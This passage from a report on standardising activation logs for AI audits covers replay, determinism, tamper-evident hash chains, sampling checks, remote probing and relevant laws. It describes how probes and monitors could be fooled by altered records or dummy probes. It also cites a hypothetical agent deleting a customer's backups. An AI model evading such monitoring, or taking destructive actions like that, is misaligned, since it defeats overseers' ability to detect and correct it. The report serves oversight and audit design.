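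Gaps can also arise by accident. When DMI-Lib can't keep up, the developer can slow the model down or drop requests from the record. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, dropping requests cut the added running time from 692% to 56%. One of the two built-in strategies drops the newest requests first, so the missing records would cluster in busy periods. If people misuse a system mostly at busy times, the remaining records would make it look safer than it is. A schema should have a field for dropped requests, with the time and reason.

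### Recomputing activations later

Replay needs the least storage by far. A model of the size in the example might have 70 billion weights, which take 140 GB, so even ten versions would fit on a few large disks. The developer has to keep:

- the exact weights of every version that it served, including quantised copies
- the full sequence of tokens, with system instructions, tool results and the model's own output
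- random seeds and settings such as the temperature
- the versions of the engine and of the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the model was divided among them
- any changes that the developer made to activations while the model ran

An auditor doesn't need the seeds if the log contains the tokens that the model chose, because the random choices don't have to be reproduced. The auditor can feed the finished text to the model as a prompt, and the model processes many tokens at once. Goodfire recorded Kimi K2 Thinking this way, at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At that speed, a billion tokens would take about 20 hours.

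Recomputed values may not match the original ones exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), summarising Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the main cause as the batch size, which depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. The usual explanation was that thousands of GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the post showed that this is at most part of the cause, since multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit.

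Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang. In 50 trials, one test prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

Even with the batch problem fixed, results can differ when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, studied models that spread each layer over several GPUs. Each GPU adds up its own share before the totals are combined, so the number of GPUs affects the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Their method makes every set-up add the numbers in the same pairs, then add those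 sums in the same pairs, and so on up to the total. It is designed to give identical results on one, two, four or eight GPUs.

Different types of GPU can still give different results, because they may use different instructions for multiplying matrices. Different software can also change the results. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with pairs of implementations that each give the same answer every time, but whose answers differ from each other. An auditor who wants an exact match therefore needs the original software and the original type of GPU, which may be hard to find several years later.

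Estimates of what determinism costs vary widely:

- *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts the slowdown at about 61.5% for the original kernels and 34% after SGLang's engineers had improved the integration.
- In *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%. The alternative proposed there checks the output afterwards and redoes any part that fails, so the cost falls mainly on the requests that need it.
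- *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each computation by padding, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.
- The developers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report deterministic kernels for both training and inference with "minimal performance overhead".

The DeepSeek figure is self-reported, but it suggests that large developers can achieve determinism with acceptable overhead if they design for it. *Vosti* proves that, under stated assumptions, one engine gives a request the same result however it batches the request, splits its prompt or reuses cached work.

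Exact replay would save a lot of storage. A developer could store a 32-byte hash of each conversation's activations, or 32 MB for a million conversations, and an auditor could recompute the activations and compare hashes. Without exact replay the hash is useless, because a single rounding difference changes it completely.

The auditor then has to compare the numbers themselves and accept small gaps, which gives a dishonest developer some room to alter the record. Suppose the auditor accepts gaps of up to 3% of a vector's length, the vector has a length of 100, and the probe's weights have a length of 1. By shifting the stored vector 3 units in the direction opposite to the probe's weights, the developer could lower the probe's raw value from 1 to −2, and so its score from 0.73 to 0.12. Rounding errors should rarely line up with the probe like this, so the auditor should compare recomputed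 scores as well as vectors. Mixture-of-experts models need more tolerance because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a tiny difference can send a token to entirely different experts.

### Checking that nobody changed the record

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The developer could hide an edit by recalculating the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to the auditor or another outside party every day. Once the auditor has Monday's hash, the developer can't rewrite Monday's entries without being caught. A digital signature, as in the agent format of Birkholz and colleagues, adds evidence of who vouched for the entry.

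A signed and chained log can still be false or incomplete. A developer can sign a false probe score, or leave out an embarrassing conversation before the chain is built, and the chain will still pass every integrity check. The auditor has to test accuracy and completeness separately.

### Checking that the record is true

To test whether stored values are true, the auditor can recompute a random sample of them. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of missing every false one is

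(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 299 randomly chosen records all pass is just under 5%. So if all 299 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are false. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 records, all of which must pass. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 3 million tokens, which would take less than four minutes at Goodfire's speed.

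The developer should hand over the hashes of the log and the weights before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise the developer could correct the chosen records, or supply a different model that reproduces the false values.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a developer who falsifies only a few important records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of a million records are false, and all 50 are among the 2,000 records of conversations in which an agent approved a payment. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole log has about a 14% chance of including at least one false record. But 2.5% of the payment records are false, so a random sample of only 120 of those has a more than 95% chance of including one. The auditor should sample more heavily wherever a false record would matter most.

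An auditor can recompute the activations to confirm that they belong to the stored text. To confirm that this text is what the user sent, the auditor also needs copies from the user's side, such as the customer's own OpenTelemetry logs.

### Checking that nothing is missing

To check that a log is complete, an auditor needs a count of requests from a separate source. If the billing system charged for 1,000,000 requests and the log contains 997,000, the developer has to account for the missing 3,000. Some may have failed, or the recording tool may have dropped them under load, but the log should show that. Bills don't cover the developer's own use of the model, so for that use, the auditor might compare the log with the records of the computers that ran the model.

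Matching totals aren't conclusive either, since a developer could replace 3,000 real conversations with 3,000 harmless ones. The auditor can guard against this by sending requests through ordinary customer accounts and checking later that each one appears in the log. By the formula above, if the developer leaves out 1% of conversations at random, 299 such requests give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the developer leaves out only conversations about cyber-attacks, the auditor will detect this only if some of the requests are about cyber-attacks.

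### What activations give away

Deleting the text of conversations and keeping only the activations would do little to protect users. In many models, the first activation vector for each token is that token's row in a table, so anyone who has the table can look up the token.

Later layers mix in information from earlier tokens, but someone with the weights can still recover the text by trial and error. The vector for the first token depends on that token alone, so they can try every token in the vocabulary and keep the best match. They then do the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, this takes at most 100 million trials, which is feasible on a few GPUs. Recovery would be harder without the weights, but someone with enough examples of texts and their activations could train a decoder. Stored activations therefore need the same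 protection as the conversations, including the same deletion dates.

The shapes of the activation arrays also reveal the model's width, its number of layers and whether it has several residual streams. Some combinations of fields reveal weights. A model multiplies its final normalised vector by a matrix to get its logits, so anyone with enough pairs of final vectors and full logits can solve for that matrix. One of Yu and colleagues' test set-ups recorded both.

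A competitor could also use activations to train a copy of the model. Yu and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate Qwen3-8B on a test of common sense. Training on the larger model's activations as well as its logits, rather than on logits alone, raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, for example from 52.2% to 55.1% for a model half as deep. The small models started from layers copied from the large one, so a competitor without those layers might gain less. Still, developers have a commercial reason not to hand over large activation logs, whatever the schema.

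### Measuring without receiving the weights

The auditor may not need to receive the activations at all. NNsight, the library that nnterp builds on, can run a measurement on a remote machine. Its developers created it together with NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service that hosts large open-weight models. A remote measurement works like this:

1. The auditor writes code that names a hook point and specifies what to do with the values there, such as applying a probe.
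2. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to the server.
3. The server runs the model and carries out the operations when it reaches the hook point.
4. The server sends back only the results that the auditor asked to save.

NDIF's models have public weights, but a developer could run a similar server for a closed model. The developer would have to restrict what the code can return, because a tool that reads activations might also be able to read weights. Capping the amount of data returned is a simple safeguard. Twenty probe scores per token for a million tokens take up 80 MB, less than 0.1% of the 140 GB of weights in the example.

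Speed shouldn't be a major obstacle. The developers of vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 test conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs.

With remote access, the auditor can't see which model is on the server, so a developer could load a safer version for the audit. Comparing the server's answers with those of the public service would catch a crude substitution, but probably not a careful one. In a secure facility, the auditor could watch the developer load the weights and check their hash against one the developer committed to earlier. The machine would have no outside connection, and the auditor would leave with the results but not the weights or raw activations. This is slower and more expensive than remote access, and the developer may learn what the auditor is looking for. It seems most worthwhile for a few important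 tests, with remote access for the rest.

### Shared code or shared logs

If an auditor can run code on both developers' models, the developers have less need to log activations in the same format. Using the same code makes the results easier to compare, because it prevents one developer from averaging over tokens while the other takes the maximum. The auditor can also ask questions that nobody thought of when the schema was written, and rerun everything when a better probe appears.

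Shared code still needs some model-specific information. vLLM Hook's configuration file for detecting prompt injection in Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 attention heads by layer and number. That list would be meaningless for Llama, so someone has to find the right heads there first. Ko and colleagues treat finding the heads as a separate step that their software doesn't cover. For a fair comparison, the developers would have to share the procedure for choosing the heads as well as the code that reads them, and the auditor would have to calibrate each detector on known cases.

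The case for logs is strongest after an incident. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's backups in March, and in June an investigator replays the conversation with a probe for destructive actions, which gives a score of 0.95. The replay shows what the probe would have found, but only log entries made in March can show whether the developer had a monitor running, whether it raised an alarm and whether anyone saw the alarm.

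A replay can also depend on things that have since changed or disappeared. The agent may have read a web page that now has different content, or received an answer from a tool that no longer exists. If a faulty GPU or a bug in the engine corrupted the activations in March, a replay without that fault would give normal values and hide the cause. A replay also needs the settings for any steering, in which a developer changes activations while the model runs to influence its behaviour. vLLM Hook lets users change these settings for each request. If the log doesn't include them, the replay won't reproduce the model as the customer used it.

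Shared code is the better choice for ordinary comparisons between developers, and the logs can then be fairly small. They need to contain the tokens and tool results, the versions and settings, the scores and alarms as they occurred, and a few thousand randomly chosen raw vectors. The auditor uses the raw vectors to check that a replay matches what the system originally computed. 3,000 vectors, each from a single layer, take up about 49 MB.

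## Who would set the schema, and when

The logs an investigator needs after an incident exist only if the developer decided beforehand to keep them. No known law requires developers to log activations in a common format. But several new rules and pledges provide for outside audits, which could give someone the authority, or at least a reason, to set such a format.

### Laws and pledges that provide for audits

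The firmest obligation comes from Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

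The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The Act's provisions on frameworks, audits and incidents never mention activations or logs, so the auditor's claim to see them probably depends on what the developer has promised. The auditor has good grounds to ask for a probe's scores and error rates if the framework relies on that probe to catch requests for help with cyber-attacks, but a weaker case for seeing activations if the framework relies on filtering the text.

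The Act requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a "machine-readable format", which is as close as it comes to prescribing a format. It doesn't supply a schema, so two developers could comply with files that have no field names in common.

Confidentiality rules may also hinder comparison. A developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid them to copy materials, take notes or remove anything, so an auditor with two clients might be unable to compare their records. The developer sends state officials a redacted copy of the audit report, which also limits what they can compare.

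The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees state laws of this kind as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency. A format that auditors settled on in Illinois might spread the same way. The Act also lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, so a federal format could later replace the Illinois one.

From January 2029, the California law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) will allow only registered auditors to carry out audits for compliance with state law. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, and keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. The law doesn't specify a log format or require data on internals. But if auditors widely accepted a schema, the standards clause could make it nearly compulsory without a new law.

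Two other provisions in California could help. Auditors must tell the state which standards they apply, and the state will publish this information, so anyone can see which standards auditors are adopting. Audit reports must also disclose material gaps in evidence or access, which should include a refusal to provide activations that the auditor needed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The wording quoted there doesn't mention activations or a log format, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies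 no single testing methodology. An auditor could confirm that two companies' monitors each work as their company intended without learning whether they detect the same thing.

The accord provides a possible venue for writing a schema, because the companies agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. It also says that turning its steps into law may make sense later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That report may influence whether the steps become law.

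Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can ask an engineer what a field means, which makes one company's records much easier to understand. This doesn't make them match another company's records unless the evaluators agree on a common set of measurements.

### What ETSI accepts as evidence

ETSI, the European standards organisation, has published a specification for audits that run continuously, ETSI TS 104 008. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how it works:

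1. The developer collects the requirements that apply to its system, for example from laws, standards and contracts.
2. It turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can check.
3. An assessment starts on a schedule or after an event, such as a model update or drift in the data.
4. Software compares the evidence with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.

The evidence can include logs, test results, model parameters and data samples. Model parameters are internals in a broad sense, but they are weights rather than activations. Activations and probe scores could presumably count as logs, but the summary doesn't mention them. External auditors can retrieve reports and evidence through a secure interface, which would suit remote measurements on a closed model.

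A new assessment after every model update is useful for probes, because their error rates can change whenever the model does. The specification is less useful for comparing companies, because the developer manages the step that produces the metrics. Two developers could both have an up-to-date "conforming" status while one limits false alarms per message and the other limits them per conversation.

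### The case for standardising now

Waiting to set a schema does the most damage where nobody keeps the necessary records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which prompts and settings were active, and who approved them. In many real deployments, this information is spread over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and some of it was never recorded. The paper therefore proposes identifiers and event schemas that different companies can share, but these cover events in a model's development and governance, not its activations.

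Activations are less urgent because a developer can recompute them later by replaying the conversation, provided it has kept the weights of retired models. The schema therefore only needs to cover the data required for a replay, and the scores and alarms as they occurred, from the start.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) called for a collective effort to develop free and widely accessible standards for audit trails. It also called for common interpretability standards in particular domains, with tests of compliance. These standards would set criteria for good explanations, such as whether an explanation accounts for different predictions for different populations. This is close to a call for standardising internals, but a developer could meet such criteria without logging any particular activation.

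Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires, so two developers could fulfil the same commitment through audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, which gives him a commercial interest in formal requirements, but the accord's wording supports the point. However, better rules for auditors wouldn't by themselves make logs comparable.

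Two further arguments for acting early have no known advocate in this form. The first is that the main interpretability tools already have names for many of the same points in an ordinary transformer, so a committee could mostly write down existing practice. This is a good reason to standardise those names, but they are less consistent than this suggests. TransformerLens recently renamed its own hook points, and the differences between tools are greatest for unusual architectures.

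Another reason to set a standard early is that separate formats become harder to replace as companies build software around them. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the accord developed its own log format. Translating directly between every pair would take 15 two-way converters (6 × 5 / 2), while using one shared format as an intermediary would take six. A seventh company would add six converters in the first case and one in the second. OpenTelemetry's old and new field names both remain in use, which shows how long such differences can last. However, a converter only works if both fields hold the same quantity, so an early standard would save a lot of work on names and units but almost none on values whose meaning nobody has established.

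### The case for waiting

A standard written around today's models could soon be out of date. DeepSeek V4, for example, has four residual streams, and a committee that wrote a field for "the residual stream" before it came out would have had no reason to say how to log more than one. Until the committee revised the field, developers would have to leave it empty or fill it with something that doesn't fit. No one is known to have made this argument in this form either, though the evidence for it is strong.

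A second argument concerns which measurements are worth recording. ISO/IEC comes close to making it in its draft logging standard, which leaves the choice of events largely to developers. For internals, an early choice could easily have been poor. If a standard had required developers to log sparse autoencoder features, many of those features would have depended on the random seed used to train the autoencoder.

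A fixed list can also become a box-ticking exercise. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), for example, lists what auditors should check for each of many controls, often whether a policy exists, who approved it and when someone last reviewed it. Under security metrics, auditors verify that the developer has defined metrics for its models, such as "adversarial flag rate". Two developers with completely different monitors could both pass this check.

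However, the guidelines also tell auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures, and many of the checks involve inspecting samples and test reports. The danger is greater for a schema that software checks automatically. Suppose the law required a field for the share of conversations that a deception probe flagged. A developer could install a probe that always gives a score of zero and report 0% every month in a valid record. If the schema also required the probe's results on known cases of deception, the auditor would see that it flagged none of the 200.

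Desai raises a related concern that if an audit's scope leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its findings for a broader endorsement. A log that looks complete could mislead people in the same way. Developers might also stop looking for better measurements once they had recorded the required ones.

The time a standard takes to come into force matters to both sides. If a schema adopted in 2027 took six years to take effect, as the first rules for car crash recorders did, it would apply from 2033, five years after the first audits in Illinois. Anyone who wants a standard by 2028 therefore has to begin soon. But a detailed list of activations chosen in 2027 would probably describe the models of 2033 poorly.

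On balance, the case for standardising now is convincing for alarms, error rates and the information needed for replay, but weak for a compulsory list of hook points or features. A standard's design determines whether it can treat the two groups differently.

### Three designs

The designs below differ in how much of the schema they fix in advance. The comparison is illustrative, since nobody is known to have tried any of them to log activations across developers.

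| | One fixed list | Core and profiles | Documentation standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | every field, including the hook points and readouts | a few fields for everyone, plus extra fields for each architecture | how to describe a measurement |
| Who maintains it | a regulator or standards body | a standards body for the core, technical groups for the profiles | a standards body for the template, each developer for its own definitions |
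| How versions change | a new edition, with a date by which everyone switches | the core changes rarely, and each profile has its own version number | the template changes rarely, but a developer can change its measurements at any time if it records the change |
| Comparable in form | yes | yes for the core, and within a profile | only the descriptions |
| Comparable in quantity | only for models that fit the definitions | for the core, and within a profile | only if developers happen to choose the same measurement |
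| Comparable in finding | only with shared test cases that resemble real use | the same | the same, and the developers must also measure the same property |

A fixed list of what to log is simplest for auditors. It works well for car crash recorders, but for AI systems it would impose strict requirements on the wrong things, such as which layer to measure.

The other extreme is the documentation standard, under which developers choose what to measure and explain their choice. ISO/IEC's draft and the ETSI specification are both fairly close to this. A documentation standard can accommodate any new architecture and requires no agreement about which readouts are best. An auditor can learn from the documentation that two developers measure different things, but can't make them measure the same thing.

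In the middle design, the core would contain whatever makes sense for any model, much like the core fields that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes for development history. For internals, the division might look like this:

| Part | Example fields |
|---|---|
| Core | hashes of the weights and tokens, software versions, times of alarms, definition of the property, results on known cases |
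| Profile for one residual stream | vector after a named layer, order of the axes |
| Profile for several residual streams | all streams, the mixing weights, order of the axes |
| Profile for mixture-of-experts layers | router scores, experts chosen for each token |

A model with several streams and a mixture of experts would use both profiles. Each record would state the versions it uses, for example "core 1.0, several streams 0.3", so that a change to one profile doesn't affect other models' records. Even if two records use the same profile, they would show only that their vectors came from the same kind of place, not that the vectors' entries correspond.

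Suppose developer A's model has one residual stream and developer B's has four, and both use a probe for cyber-attack requests. Under the fixed list, B has to fit its four streams into one field, and the auditor gets two vectors that look comparable but aren't. With profiles, a program can detect that the vectors have different types and reject the comparison. It can still compare the core fields, where A reports catching 120 of 200 known requests and B reports 130 of the same 200. Under the documentation standard, B might have used its own test set, and the auditor would have to ask for a new test.

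A shared core with architecture-specific profiles therefore seems the best fit, because it puts the comparison where it is most likely to work. The main weakness is that a developer could avoid comparison by claiming that its architecture needs its own profile. The maintainers should require evidence for such claims, and the core should be useful enough that an auditor can manage without any profile.

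The designs can also be adopted in sequence. Developers could start documenting their measurements before the 2028 audits, and the standards body could move a field into the core once it had passed a test. A reasonable test would be whether separate teams get the same value for the same public model and whether the definition still works for a new architecture.

### Why developers may hold back

Even a well-designed standard may be bad for the companies that adopt it first. Avin and colleagues point out that a developer that reports incidents risks its reputation, especially if it can't trust competitors to report theirs. Internal monitoring has the same problem. If company A runs ten monitors and reports 40 confirmed problems in a year, while company B runs two and reports three, B looks safer even if its system is worse.

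A compulsory core would reduce this disadvantage by making both developers test for the same properties. Until there is one, Avin and colleagues suggest that companies could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. This could work for patterns such as "a probe stopped detecting cyber-attacks after an update". It wouldn't help a customer compare A with B, because the customer needs to know which company each record came from.

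Developers also have reasons to support a standard. One set of records could serve several audits, and a company with good monitoring could use them to prove it. Large companies might push for expensive requirements that smaller rivals can't meet. Desai warns that an assurance process too costly for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market, and suggests matching expectations to the risks. Illinois limits its audits to large developers, but customers may expect the same records from smaller developers too. A short core schema would keep costs down, especially if the required tests could run on a sample of conversations.

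Trade secrets are a more direct obstacle, because even stating that a model uses the profile for several residual streams reveals part of its design. The auditor could see the profile fields in confidence, while the public sees only the test results from the core. Illinois already allows most of this. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits, and audit work papers that reach the state are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

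California's ten-year rule is another reason to standardise test results rather than activations. Auditors have to keep the documents that support their results, and a developer will be much more willing to let them keep a table of test outcomes than a disk full of activations.

### Competition law

Competitors that meet to agree on standards may attract attention from competition authorities. They could design a log format that suits their own products and shuts out rivals, exchange commercially sensitive information at the meetings, or agree to leave out a measurement that would embarrass all of them. The companies that signed the White House accord plan to hold standards meetings.

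Avin and colleagues accept that industry standards can raise such concerns, but argue that experience in other safety-critical industries shows ways to address them. The table applies their three remedies to a logging schema.

| Remedy | What it could mean for a schema | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments mandate the standard | a regulator adopts the core and makes it compulsory | slow to introduce and to revise |
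| Companies develop a voluntary standard in an open and participatory way | public drafts, with auditors, researchers and small developers taking part | large companies can afford to send more people |
| Everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | free definitions and software, and equal access to the official tests | some test cases must stay secret |

Going by the published descriptions, the accord doesn't yet provide any of these safeguards. It is voluntary, and it provides for meetings of the participating companies but doesn't promise anyone else a place. The companies could fix this fairly easily by taking their proposals to an open standards body and publishing the drafts.

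Avin and colleagues add that third-party audits avoid several competition problems. An auditor can examine A's and B's records in confidence and publish the comparison without showing either company the other's data. The auditor, or a public body, could also hold the secret test cases and run them on equal terms for any developer, large or small, so no company would control the test.
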